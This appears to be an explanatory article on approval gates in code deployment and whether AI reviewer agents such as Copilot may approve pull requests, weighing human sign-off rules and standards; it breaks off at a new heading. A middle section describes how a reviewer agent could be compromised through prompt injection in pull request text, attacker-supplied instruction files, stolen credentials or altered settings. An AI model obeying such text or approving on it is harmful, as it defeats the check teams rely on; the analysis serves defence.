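# Approval gates in software deployment and the risk of a compromised AI reviewer

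## How a change is approved and deployed

An approval gate is a step in software development that stops a change until an authorised party approves it. Teams place gates between the engineer who writes a change and production, the live system that customers use. They do this partly for quality, because a second reader often catches mistakes the author missed, and partly for security. A gate can enforce separation of duties, a rule that no single party can complete a sensitive action alone, so that one dishonest engineer, or a thief with one engineer's password, can't change the live system without someone else's approval.

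On most teams, the person authorised to approve a change has been a colleague, helped by automated tests. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a service where many companies store and review their code. In September 2026, its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators may let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the approvals a change needs. An AI reviewer makes mistakes, as people do. It also reads text written by whoever submitted the change, acts through an account with permissions, and runs under settings that somebody can edit. An attacker who can influence any of these may be able to influence the approval. How useful that approval is to the attacker depends on where it comes in the process between writing the code and deploying it, and on what other safeguards the change must pass.

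### From pull request to merge

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a payment service that sends each customer's charge to a card processor and waits two seconds for an answer. If no answer comes, the service sends the charge again. Some customers have paid twice because the processor was slow and had already taken the money the first time. An engineer wants to lengthen the wait to five seconds. She changes one line in the file that handles charges and adds a short test. While making these changes, she also raises the version number of a dependency, a piece of outside code that the service relies on, in the project's dependency file.

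The shop keeps its code in a repository, which holds every file and a history of every edit. An engineer makes her edits on a branch, a parallel copy of the code, rather than on the main version. She saves them as commits, each recorded with a name and a time. Then she opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main version. (GitLab calls this a merge request.) The pull request contains a title, a description written by the engineer, and the diff, which shows the exact lines added, removed or altered. The system does not require the description to match the diff.

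Opening the pull request also starts the pipeline, the automated sequence that tests, builds and deploys a change. Its early results appear as status checks, which either pass or fail, and a gate can require them to pass. Here the pipeline runs the service's existing tests and the engineer's new one, and perhaps scans for dependencies with known flaws. The tests can show that the service now waits five seconds, but not whether that is a sensible wait or whether customers will accept it at the checkout, so somebody has to read the change.

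Before a change merges, it must pass an approval gate called the source gate. On GitHub, this gate is a set of rules that protect the main branch. Anyone who can read the repository may review a change by commenting, requesting changes or approving it, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. But GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that once a team requires reviews, a change can reach the protected branch only through a pull request with the required number of approvals from people with write permission, who may change the code themselves. When the pull request has those approvals and the checks have passed, a member of the team merges it.

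Teams can also let GitHub merge a change automatically once every condition holds. Whoever gives the last missing approval then in effect performs the merge, which matters more when the reviewer is software than when it is a colleague.

### The settings that bind the source gate

Requiring approval can be a weak check on its own. If the shop requires one approval and sets no other rules, any colleague with write permission can approve the payment change, even one who has never worked on payments. The usual remedy is a list of code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files. If the shop requires code-owner review and names two payments engineers as owners of the charge-handling file, the pull request needs approval from one of them, regardless of who else approves it.

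GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* extends the ban to an engineer who assigned a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, and who therefore cannot approve the pull request that Copilot raises. Without that extension, one person could order a change and approve it, with an AI system as the nominal author. GitLab also bars authors by default, but GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes two gaps. An author can override the ban by editing the approval rule on an individual merge request, unless the project locks its rules. People who add commits to someone else's merge request can also approve it, including their own commits, unless the project forbids this.

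Code can also change after it has been approved. Suppose a payments engineer approves the five-second wait on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a new commit on the same branch changes the account that receives the money, which the engineer has not reviewed. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation, warns that faulty code can reach the main branch this way without review, and that an attacker may add dangerous code just before the merge. The remedy is to dismiss approvals when new commits arrive. GitHub offers this as an option. It records the state of the diff at the moment of approval and withdraws the approval if the diff later changes. GitLab removes approvals by default, but it also compares a fingerprint of the changes, so a branch can keep its approvals when it is only brought up to date with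 the main version.

Dismissing all approvals after each late correction is tiresome on large pull requests with many reviewers, because everyone must review again. GitHub therefore has a milder setting that keeps older approvals but requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest commits to approve them. GitHub still recommends full dismissal as safer for teams worried about "hijacked" pull requests, in which unapproved content is added to an approved pull request.

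Required status checks block a merge until every named check reports "success", "skipped" or "neutral", so a required test that the pipeline skipped can satisfy the rule. Any person or program with write permission can set the state of any check, unless the team selects one app from a menu as the check's only accepted source. Otherwise, a green tick beside the payment tests shows only that some account with write permission reported a pass. By default, the rule also requires the branch to contain the latest version of main before it merges, because two changes that each passed their own tests can break the service together.

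A reviewer with admin permission can block a merge by requesting changes, and the block normally lasts until that reviewer approves. But if the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the block. To prevent this, a team has to restrict the power to dismiss blocks to named people.

By default, GitHub's branch rules do not apply to people with admin permission, so owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved. This exemption is useful in emergencies. If a payment service fails at night, it loses money until someone repairs it, and there may be no second engineer awake to approve the fix. A team can remove the exemption with a single setting. If it does not, the approval requirement will not stop an attacker who takes over an administrator's account, which is the kind of account attackers most want.

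### Build, deployment gate and release

After a change is merged, which does not yet affect customers, the pipeline builds the service, turning source code into the packaged program that the shop's servers run. The program that customers use is now a separate object from the code that people reviewed, so SLSA, an industry specification for the security of this process, distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the code reflects what its producer intended, went through the expected steps and was not altered after it was accepted. Build integrity means that the package was built from those unaltered sources, following the producer's build instructions.

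Two of the specification's examples show which attacks code review can catch. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that diverted funds to the contractor, and review by another person could have caught it. At SolarWinds, a software company, attackers took over the build platform and inserted their code during each build, so it never appeared in the source that a reviewer would read. The specification relies on provenance to guard against build tampering. Provenance is a signed record of the source, build system and steps that produced a piece of software.

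A new version may have to pass a deployment gate, an approval gate between the built version and its release to production. On GitHub, the team sets this up through an environment, a named destination such as "production" with its own rules and secrets. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers, but only one approval is needed, so each added reviewer increases the number of people who can approve a deployment alone. Reviewers need only read access to the repository. An optional setting stops the person who started a deployment from approving it. As at the source gate, administrators can bypass the rules unless the team turns that option off.

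The shop can also restrict which branches may deploy to production. If it allows only protected branches, code can arrive only through the reviewed main version, so the deployment gate is at least as strong as the source gate. But if no branch in the repository has protection rules, this setting lets every branch deploy.

GitHub lets teams automate this gate by connecting outside services, including those of the monitoring companies Datadog and Honeycomb, that can approve a deployment. An AI reviewer at the source gate is therefore less of a departure from existing practice than it may seem. However, a system that interprets code and prose has far more input it could misinterpret than a monitoring service that measures error rates.

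Approving a deployment also gives the job access to secrets. The payment service needs a key to charge cards, and the shop stores that key as a secret in the production environment. No pipeline job can read it until a required reviewer approves. When the reviewer clicks "Approve and deploy", GitHub lets the job proceed and gives it access to every secret in the environment, so any harmful step in the job gets the key too.

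The arrangement works only if the key is stored nowhere else. GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment* explains that anyone who can edit the pipeline's workflow files can create a new environment by naming one. The new environment starts with no rules and no secrets, and only administrators can configure it. A job sent there avoids the gate but also lacks the key. Smaller companies may not have the gate, because GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans offer required reviewers only for public repositories.

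In the example, a payments engineer who did not write the change sees the request on Thursday and approves it. The change is then released, and customers' payments run through the new code. GitHub's rules accept his approval whether he read the diff again or relied on the merged change's passing checks and earlier approval.

### What a reviewer agent reads and does

A reviewer agent is an AI system that reads a pull request and comments on it, approves it or asks for changes. GitHub's own is Copilot code review. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it combines the code changes, context such as the pull request's title and body, and any custom instructions into a single prompt, the text sent to the language model. For the payment change, the model therefore receives the edited lines, the engineer's explanation and the shop's review rules as one text.

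The agent also reads code outside the diff. GitHub states that Copilot analyses the whole repository for context, and since December 2026 Copilot has given one change to several AI reviewers at once. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) says that in the more thorough tiers, an additional reviewer checks their findings and can open files outside the change. In GitHub's example, one reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, and Copilot had grounds to drop the warning because another file already handled that case. Reading more of the repository improves the comments, but it also means that more text can influence the verdict.

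That text includes project instructions, which are plain-language files in the repository. The shop might use one to say that every change to charge handling needs a test. In June, GitHub (2026) removed a 4,000-character limit on how much of such a file the agent would read, and let administrators exclude chosen paths from its view. Copilot can also use skills, which are instructions for particular tasks, and connections to outside systems such as issue trackers and incident tools. It is more likely to consult these when the pull request's description refers to them, for instance by citing an issue number. The author's description therefore affects where the agent looks as well as what it reads first.

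AI agents differ in how much of the discussion on a pull request they receive. GitHub notes that people can see replies to Copilot's comments but Copilot cannot. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents for GitHub, in November 2026, and one of these agents acts on feedback from teammates.

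Copilot does not review logs, SVG images, or the files that list dependencies. In the payment example, it skips the line with the new version number, even though a dependency brings in far more code than the two-second wait did. A pipeline scan or a code owner has to check that line instead.

Copilot gathers context for a review in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Teams can install tools in that environment in advance and set firewall rules on which internet addresses Copilot can reach. By default, Copilot has a tool for controlling a web browser. If GitHub Actions is down, Copilot still delivers a more limited review.

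Copilot's output takes one of three forms. By default, it leaves a comment, which does not count as a required approval. Each review also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment is advisory and does not count either, though a busy colleague may rely on it. Copilot can submit an approval that satisfies the required-approvals rule, as a teammate's would, only if administrators enable this. Administrators can limit these approvals to chosen file paths, and GitHub dismisses an approval if new commits follow. GitHub still advises teams to add a human review, since Copilot misses problems and sometimes reports ones that do not exist.

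Anthropic's counterpart, Claude Approvals, is in beta. It approves routine changes and sends the others to a person, following a policy that the team writes in plain language and stores in the repository. The Tech Portal reports that a pull request can be merged without any human involvement if automatic merging is on and the policy allows it.

### Three routes to a compromised reviewer agent

A reviewer agent is compromised if an attacker controls or can steer its verdict through what it reads, its credentials or its configuration. An agent that merely overlooks a bug is not compromised. This distinction matters when judging the risk from test scores, because an attacker chooses which change a compromised agent gets wrong, whereas an ordinary agent's errors are not targeted.

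**Misleading material** requires the least access, because an attacker who can open a pull request already supplies much of what the agent reads. Prompt injection is text in the material an AI system processes that the system follows as an instruction. It is possible here because a single prompt contains both the author's words and the team's rules. A framing effect is subtler and occurs when the way a change is described alters a reviewer's judgment of the same code. It can affect human reviewers too.

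Copilot reads project instructions and skills from the proposed branch, so that a team can try out new instructions in the same pull request that introduces them. This also lets the person who proposes a change propose the rules for its review. A team can protect itself by naming code owners for the instruction files and leaving those files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve. It can also limit who may request a review, because by default GitHub lets people with a Copilot licence from outside the organisation request one.

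**Credentials** are the tokens and permissions through which the agent acts. An attacker who steals them can submit the approval directly, without deceiving the model. Excessive credentials are a separate weakness. If the agent holds permissions that reviewing does not require, an attacker who deceives it can gain more than a wrong verdict. When GitHub's coding agent opens a pull request, automated workflows wait by default for a person's approval, because the workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. In 2026, GitHub gave administrators the option to remove that wait to get test results faster (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*).

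**Configuration** covers the settings that decide what the agent reads and how much its approval counts. In November 2026 GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that teams can manage these settings through programming interfaces, from enterprise policy down to a single repository. This saves a company with hundreds of repositories a lot of manual work, but a stolen administrator token could also change the reviewer's rules in many places quickly. With Claude Approvals the policy is a file in the repository. Changes to that file deserve at least as careful a review as changes to the payment code, because an altered setting affects every later pull request until somebody notices, while a misleading description affects only one.

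What an attacker gets from each route depends on the gate.

| Route | At the source gate | At the deployment gate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading material | An approval for one change. It merges only if no other condition is missing; code owners and required checks still apply. | Little direct effect where a named person approves, unless that person relies on the earlier verdict. Software that approves deployments can be open to false input of its own. |
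| Stolen or excessive credentials | Approvals without any review. With write permission, also false results on checks that no app is tied to; with admin permission, a bypass. | Nothing, unless the agent's account or app can approve deployments or has admin permission. If it can, the attacker's code runs with production secrets. |
| Altered configuration | Approvals that count where they did not before, or files that drop out of the agent's view. | Fewer reviewers, self-approval or a bypass. On GitHub this takes admin permission. |

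An attacker who deceives only the reviewer agent can get a change into the main branch. If a separate party controls the deployment gate and checks what it approves, that party must also fail before the change reaches customers. Many pipelines have no deployment gate and release every merge automatically, so approving the pull request also approves the release. If such a pipeline requires only one approval, has no code owners and merges automatically, a single approval from a reviewer agent could release a change to the payment service to customers.

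People who agree on how this process works still disagree about whose approval, if anyone's, should be required to deploy a change. Some would keep requiring a person to approve every change. Others would let a reviewer agent's approval count, at least for routine changes, because human reviewers are slow and also make mistakes. A third group distrusts approvals in general and would rely mainly on independent verification, meaning checks whose result does not depend on the author's account of the change or on the reviewer's verdict.

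## The case for a human approval on every change

Supporters of mandatory human approval would let a reviewer agent comment on a change or block it, but would still require a person other than the author to approve it. They can accept that software finds bugs that people miss, because their argument is about who is accountable for an approval, what the approver knows, and how easily an attacker can control the approver.

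Suppose the longer wait in the payment service leads to a new run of double charges. The shop can ask the engineer who approved the change what he checked. It can retrain him, withdraw his approval rights or, if he took a bribe, dismiss him and call the police. Knowing this gives him a reason to check the change carefully. A reviewer agent leaves a log of its verdict but has no job or freedom to lose. The administrator who let its approvals count bears some responsibility, but she made a general decision, perhaps months earlier, and never saw this change.

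An approver may also know things that nobody has recorded in the repository. A payments engineer might remember that customers abandon the checkout after about three seconds, or that the card processor is about to fix the delay itself. The engineer can also ask the author why a change to a waiting time includes a new version of a dependency. A team can give an agent more documents to read, but somebody has to write them and keep them current.

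An engineer who finds a line in a pull request telling reviewers to approve it is more likely to report it than to obey. An AI reviewer may obey, because its prompt mixes the author's words with the team's rules. A misleading description can deceive an engineer too, but an attacker has to deceive each human approver separately. One AI reviewer may check changes for hundreds of repositories, so wording that misleads it in one could work in the others. Human approval adds this protection only if a person actually reviews the change. A gate can check only which account approved, so an attacker who steals an engineer's password can approve a change that no one at the company has read.

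### Two keys and two people

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One is separation of privilege: where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. The paper credits R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Its examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. Once different parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects.

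The principle of separation of privilege does not require both keyholders to be human. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that distinct programs, organisations or individuals could be responsible for the keys, so a reviewer agent could hold one. The harder condition for an agent to meet is that no single deception may open the lock. The author of a change already holds one key, and if text in her pull request can steer the agent, she controls both. A human approver who trusts her description without reading the diff gives her much the same power.

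The paper's glossary supports human approval more directly. It defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment and so discourages abuse. A required review is similar to that. However, Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that departs from one calls for a careful look but is not automatically wrong.

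Separation of duty has a longer history in accounting than in computing. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought it into computer security with *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military rules mainly protected secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error. Companies had long controlled fraud by having different people order goods, record their arrival and authorise payment. An employee who records a fake delivery cannot also authorise the payment, so stealing takes collusion. Clark and Wilson added that a company can make collusion riskier by picking at random who performs each step, because conspirators cannot count on being assigned together.

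They turned this practice into rules for computer systems. Users could change important data only through procedures that someone had certified as keeping the data valid. The system had to identify each user, restrict that user to listed procedures and data, and keep a log from which an auditor could reconstruct events. Their most basic rule for separating duties was that no one who could create or certify a procedure could run it on live data. Under that rule, the engineer who writes the online shop's new payment code would not put it into production herself.

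Clark and Wilson's rule divides duties between people, and in their model, software is something people certify and run. An AI reviewer fits that role awkwardly because it is hard to certify. Someone would have to show that it reaches sound verdicts on whatever it reads, but a language model's verdict may depend on how a change is described.

Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a workshop in October 1987, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records. Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, criticized the paper. They described a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions and enforced a sensible separation of duty, yet failed to meet its rules. They also gave an example of dynamic separation of duty, in which what a person may do with an item depends on what that person has already done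 with it. Code review usually works this way. Two payments engineers can both write changes and approve each other's, but neither can approve their own.

### What current standards require

Version 1.2 of SLSA, an industry specification for source and build integrity, contains the most explicit requirement for human approval. At Level 4, the highest level of its *Source* requirements, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization" to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer does not qualify, however accurate it is.

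The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an engineer uploads the payment change, one colleague's approval is enough. If an agent uploads it, two people have to review it, because the agent does not count as one of the two people. An engineer who generates the same code with an AI assistant and uploads it under her own name appears to need only one colleague's approval, since the rule depends on who uploaded the change, not who wrote it.

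Level 4 lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy, for example by letting it merge a change that two parties have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. The exemption waives the second approval for the robot's contributions but does not let the robot count as a second person. A trusted robot must also have an identity and a codebase that no one can influence unilaterally. That condition suits a program whose code determines what it does. Even if a reviewer agent's code is secure, someone who opens a pull request can influence the agent's verdict through the text it reads, and the definition does not address that case.

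A team whose only second approval comes from an agent can still claim Level 3. That level requires the team to enforce controls it chooses and to document what they mean. Customers can then see which controls the team enforced and decide whether they are enough.

Two other rulebooks that matter to many companies, NIST SP 800-53 and PCI DSS, contain less about people than SLSA does. NIST SP 800-53, now in its fifth revision, is the US government's catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies must use it, and many private firms adopt it. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. The online shop handles card payments, so its contracts probably require it to comply.

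| Rule | What it requires | Must a second party be a person? |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA Source Level 4 | Two trusted persons agree to each change to a protected branch. | Yes, by definition, apart from exempted robots' changes. |
| NIST AC-5, separation of duties | The organisation identifies which duties of individuals it must separate, and sets access rights to match. | It concerns individuals, but the organisation decides whether approving code is one of the duties. |
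| NIST CM-3, change control | The organisation reviews proposed changes and approves or rejects them, considering security and privacy. | Not stated. |
| NIST CM-5, access restrictions for change | The organisation defines and enforces who may change the system. | Not stated. An optional enhancement adds dual authorisation, which NIST explains as two qualified individuals. |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3 and 6.2.3.1, code review | The company reviews its custom software before release. If the review is manual, someone other than the author does it and management approves the result. | Only for manual reviews. The standard also allows automated ones. |
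| PCI DSS 6.5.1, change control | Each production change has documented approval by authorised parties. | Not stated. |

None of the three basic NIST controls in the table explicitly requires a second engineer to approve every pull request. An auditor may well infer that requirement from the three together, because a required approval is a convenient way to show that one person cannot change the system alone. The inference is reasonable, but a company could also meet the controls by separating the people who write code from the people who deploy it. Under PCI DSS, an auditor may take "authorised parties" to mean people, as it nearly always has in practice, but the wording does not settle whether a company could authorise an agent.

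Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, an article for German software teams, points out that a required approval often implements a commitment the company has made in a certification, a customer contract or an internal policy. He advises teams to check whether that commitment refers to "a second developer", "a second person", "an independent reviewer" or just "an approval", and to ask their auditor before letting Copilot's approval count. Otherwise, a team could satisfy every GitHub setting and still break a promise made by the sales or legal department.

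### Changes that one person orders from an agent

Coding agents make it less clear who wrote a change. GitHub's ban on self-approval also covers an engineer who asks Copilot to make the payment service wait longer, but GitHub's and Microsoft's documentation differ on how the ban works.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that the requester's approval does not count toward the required number and that another reviewer must approve. An earlier GitHub wording said explicitly that the requester may still submit an approval. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says that the requester cannot approve at all, and that the rule is meant to ensure an independent review. Under either description, someone else must approve the change before it can be merged.

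It is less clear whether that reviewer must be a person. Microsoft's page calls for human approval of Copilot's pull requests, while GitHub's refers only to another reviewer. The difference mattered little until September, when GitHub let administrators count Copilot's own approvals. A team that wants a second person to review the changes a colleague requests from Copilot should write that into its own rules, for example by requiring a code owner's approval.

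It is even harder to tell who requested a change when the request comes from a group chat. In August, GitHub (2026) let teams start Copilot sessions from Microsoft Teams, a workplace messaging service. Anyone in the conversation can add context and help steer the work, though only people with write access to the repository can have Copilot change code. A product manager, two engineers and a contractor might all shape the same change. If only the engineer who gave the final command were barred from approving it, the other engineer could approve work he had helped to direct.

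GitHub responded by letting administrators require one more approval for pull requests from the Teams integration, so a repository that normally needs two approvals needs three. GitHub says the purpose is to keep "a human in the loop" before agent-written work ships. The setting is optional, and it does not identify who influenced the change. If several people in the chat have write access, they could still supply many of the approvals. The German article *Ein @GitHub-Mention macht den Teams-Kanal zur Kommandozentrale* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether three reviewers check more carefully than two. Each of the three may assume that the others have read the diff.

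### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had tightened human approval in response to a series of outages on its shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the report and said that junior and mid-level engineers already needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026) was more cautious in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, had reportedly written in an email that a weekly operations meeting would introduce such a requirement among other safeguards.

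Amazon told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also told Fortune (2026) that reports of new approval requirements were inaccurate and that the meeting was routine. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting.

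Managers may have discussed a sign-off rule and never adopted it, which would fit both the reported email and the denial. Either way, Amazon is a poor example of a large company that responded to AI errors by requiring senior approval, although commentators have used it as one.

The accounts of the outages are also disputed. In its published reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Fortune quotes a more specific explanation from the company, that an engineer followed inaccurate advice an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a colleague who knew the wiki was out of date might have caught the error, but the incident also shows that a person can miss such an error, as the engineer did.

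### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection to requiring human approval on every change is that people who approve many changes stop reading them. Cornelißen observes that GitHub's rule counts approvals but doesn't check whether anyone read the change. He describes a bot that opens thirty pull requests a week to update dependencies, until somebody approves them without reading. He argues that a machine review that examines the diff is better than a human review that doesn't. He adds that some people work on a repository alone, with no colleague to ask, and that a team spread over three continents may wait a day for approval of a single line.

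Human review gets harder as changes arrive faster. SLSA gives the example of a team that tries to merge 60 changes an hour, which gives a reviewer about a minute to check a change against the current version of the main branch before that version is out of date. SLSA suggests collecting approved changes on a separate branch and merging them together. This leaves more time for review, but somebody still has to read the same amount of code, and coding agents are likely to increase that amount.

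Supporters of human approval can reply that a sign-off is useful even when the reviewer hasn't read the change. It puts a second name on the record, so an investigator knows whom to question. It can also deter a dishonest engineer, who cannot be sure that her colleague will skip the diff this time and risks her job if he reads it. Handing approval to an agent because people were careless would give up both benefits. On this view, it is better to have the agent read every diff and report what it finds, while a person still decides.

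Teams can also try to make human approval more meaningful by keeping pull requests small and sending each one to someone who knows the code. SLSA's optional controls include expert review, in which a member of the responsible expert group approves each part of a change. For the most security-conscious repositories, SLSA also describes dismissing all of the experts' approvals after any modification to the change. Both controls depend on having enough experts with enough time.

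The reply is stronger on accountability than on catching harmful code. Naming the approver helps an investigation, but an outside attacker with an engineer's stolen account may not care about one. The approver helps against that attacker only if they read the diff and recognise what is wrong with it, so the case also depends on how well human reviewers perform in studies.

The word "every" is the hardest part of the position to defend. Requiring a person to approve each of the thirty dependency updates uses up attention that the payment change needs, but exempting them means trusting a bot with files that bring in large amounts of outside code. A supporter could accept exemptions for changes that can do little harm, such as corrections to a help page, and keep the human requirement for everything that touches payments, passwords or dependencies. That rule is more workable, but the supporter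 then concedes that some changes can go ahead without a person's approval, and the team has to decide which ones.

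## The case for letting an AI reviewer's approval count

Supporters of counting an AI reviewer's approval argue that coding agents now produce more changes than engineers can read carefully, so engineers who must approve every change mostly click approve without a careful reading. A reviewer agent reads the thirtieth pull request of the week as fully as the first. If a team exempts help-page corrections from human approval, supporters would rather have the agent read them than merge them unread. The team can let the agent approve help pages without trusting it with payment code, by limiting its approvals to changes where a mistake would do little harm and an engineer could undo it within minutes.

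This argument only requires the agent to review routine changes better than a busy team does in practice, and busy teams sometimes don't review them at all. The agent doesn't have to be better than a careful engineer.

### More changes than people can read

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* (7 May 2026) reported that Copilot had carried out over 60 million code reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involved an agent. GitHub had already published the same total in March, in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, so the true number in May was probably higher.

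Agents also write a growing share of the changes. More than 40% of the pull requests opened in September began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report as summarised in Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. El Español's *GitHub refuerza Copilot combinando modelos de IA y reforzando su infraestructura* (2026) puts that month's commits at 7.4 billion, five times as many as a year earlier. A commit can be a single line, so review work has not necessarily grown fivefold, but few teams can have added reviewers nearly that fast. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that 40% of the 200 senior security and technology leaders surveyed by ArmorCode, a security company, named AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge.

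These numbers show how much code needs review, but not whether an agent approves well. Copilot could not approve anything when GitHub counted its 60 million reviews. As late as July, GitHub's documentation stated that Copilot always left a comment rather than an approval. In GitHub's May post, Andrea Griffiths responded to the volume by advising teams to let Copilot read first and to treat its review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement".

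Supporters go further than Griffiths because, even if a comment speeds up a person's review, the change still has to wait for that person to get to it. Anthropic made this argument when it launched Claude Ship, its set of review agents. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes a passage in which the company grants that most teams want a person to approve every change, which is "easy to keep up with when people write every line". But Claude writes most of the code on the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the company wanted the steps after coding to be as fast.

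People may also be poor judges of AI-generated code. *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study cited by Griffiths, found that agents' changes were more repetitive than people's, but reviewers felt better about approving them. A New Relic study mentioned by Help Net Security is a reason for caution, though, because it found that AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical problems in running systems as code that engineers had written and colleagues had reviewed. The two sets of code seem to differ both in who wrote them and in how they were reviewed, so the study cannot show how much of the gap a human reviewer would have closed.

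An agent's review is quick and usually cheap. In GitHub's tests, which Help Net Security reported in December, the median Copilot review took about four minutes at the two lower effort levels and cost $0.19 at Lite and $1.18 at Balanced. At Max, the most thorough level, it took 12 minutes and cost $7.90. In August, GitHub removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines, so Copilot can now review very large pull requests. It still skips some kinds of file, which its overview has listed under "Files not reviewed" since November. Even an agent that reads every file may reach different verdicts on the same code, because separate runs of the same model can find different bugs.

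### How Copilot's approval comes to count

Suppose the shop wants Copilot to approve corrections to its help pages. GitHub explained on 1 September that Copilot's approvals are off by default and that administrators at three levels control them. Enterprise administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide, but they cannot switch approvals on for everyone. An organisation's administrators can turn approvals on for all its repositories or only chosen ones, turn them off, or leave the decision to each repository's administrators. Repository administrators can switch approvals on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so the shop's administrator enters only the help-page folder.

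An engineer opens a pull request that corrects a help page, and Copilot reviews it. Copilot's overview comment includes an advisory assessment whether or not its approvals are switched on. If they are on, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward the number the branch requires. If the branch requires two, the change still needs an approval from someone else.

If the engineer pushes another commit, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reviews the new version only if somebody asks it to or the team has turned on automatic reviews of new pushes.

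The path limit is the strongest of these controls because it does not depend on the model's judgment. An attacker may get Copilot to approve a harmful change to charge handling, but that approval should not count if the file is outside the permitted paths. The shop should still test what happens when one pull request changes both a help page and payment code. Requiring a code owner's approval for the payment code adds a second barrier.

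GitHub launched the feature as a public preview. In late September, its documentation still carried that label and a warning that approvals might change, and GitHub's November update did not announce a final release. The October launches that El Español describes, including AI scans of pull requests and a firewall against malicious packages, add checks without expanding Copilot's power to approve. In November, GitHub also made many review settings available to outside programs, but the ones it listed, such as review effort and the use of custom instructions, did not include approvals.

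Copilot's reviewer has changed more than its approval feature. GitHub scheduled teams on the default review effort to move from Lite to Balanced on 28 September, according to the German article *GitHub Copilot: Neue Billing-Regeln sofort prüfen*. In November, GitHub gave Balanced three reviewer models and another model to combine their findings. If the shop had tested Copilot's judgment in early September, it would have tested a different reviewer from the one in use by mid-November.

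### Where other teams draw the line

Anthropic divides pull request work among several agents. Code Review posts findings, while PR Steward repairs failed checks and responds to feedback but cannot approve or merge anything. A separate agent, Claude Approvals, can approve pull requests, but only "the ones that a team's policy allows" (Anthropic, 2026). This division keeps the agent that repairs a change from approving it, although a blind spot shared by all of Anthropic's agents would affect both steps.

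Anthropic's internal rules are stricter than the product requires. Spargo (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, describes a system of risk groups. Updates to written instructions may need no human approval once automated checks pass, ordinary product changes may need one reviewer, and the riskiest changes may need two. So Anthropic, which sells the approving agent, appears to keep human reviewers on much of its own product code. Spargo adds that a customer can decide whether the author counts toward the required human approvals. If the author counts, a rule requiring one human approval may be met without a second person.

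Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a documentation fix at Anthropic. A customer had misunderstood a page of technical documentation, and a product manager asked Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent, whether anyone was fixing it. Claude Tag opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals approved the change, and it merged that evening. Help Net Security does not specify whether the documentation reviewer was a person, so a human may have reviewed the change before it merged. The change was still a good candidate for light review, because an error would most likely have confused another customer and done no worse harm.

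Under the rule in karectl's *ADR-0010 — Two-Person Review Rule* (2025), an agent does the first review and a person does the second. The rule covers data, not code, and applies when a researcher asks to take results out of a protected research environment. If the agent requests changes or escalates the case, the person must do a full review, and an escalated case also goes to a senior checker. If the agent approves, the person may accept its findings without examining each item again, and the log records that choice.

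The log lets an auditor see which releases a person really checked. But the rule requires a full human review only when the agent has raised a concern, so someone who misleads the agent into approving also removes the requirement for a review that might have exposed the deception. A software team that borrowed the scheme could fix this by having the person read every change, or a random sample of those the agent approves.

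### A risk-tier policy for the payment service

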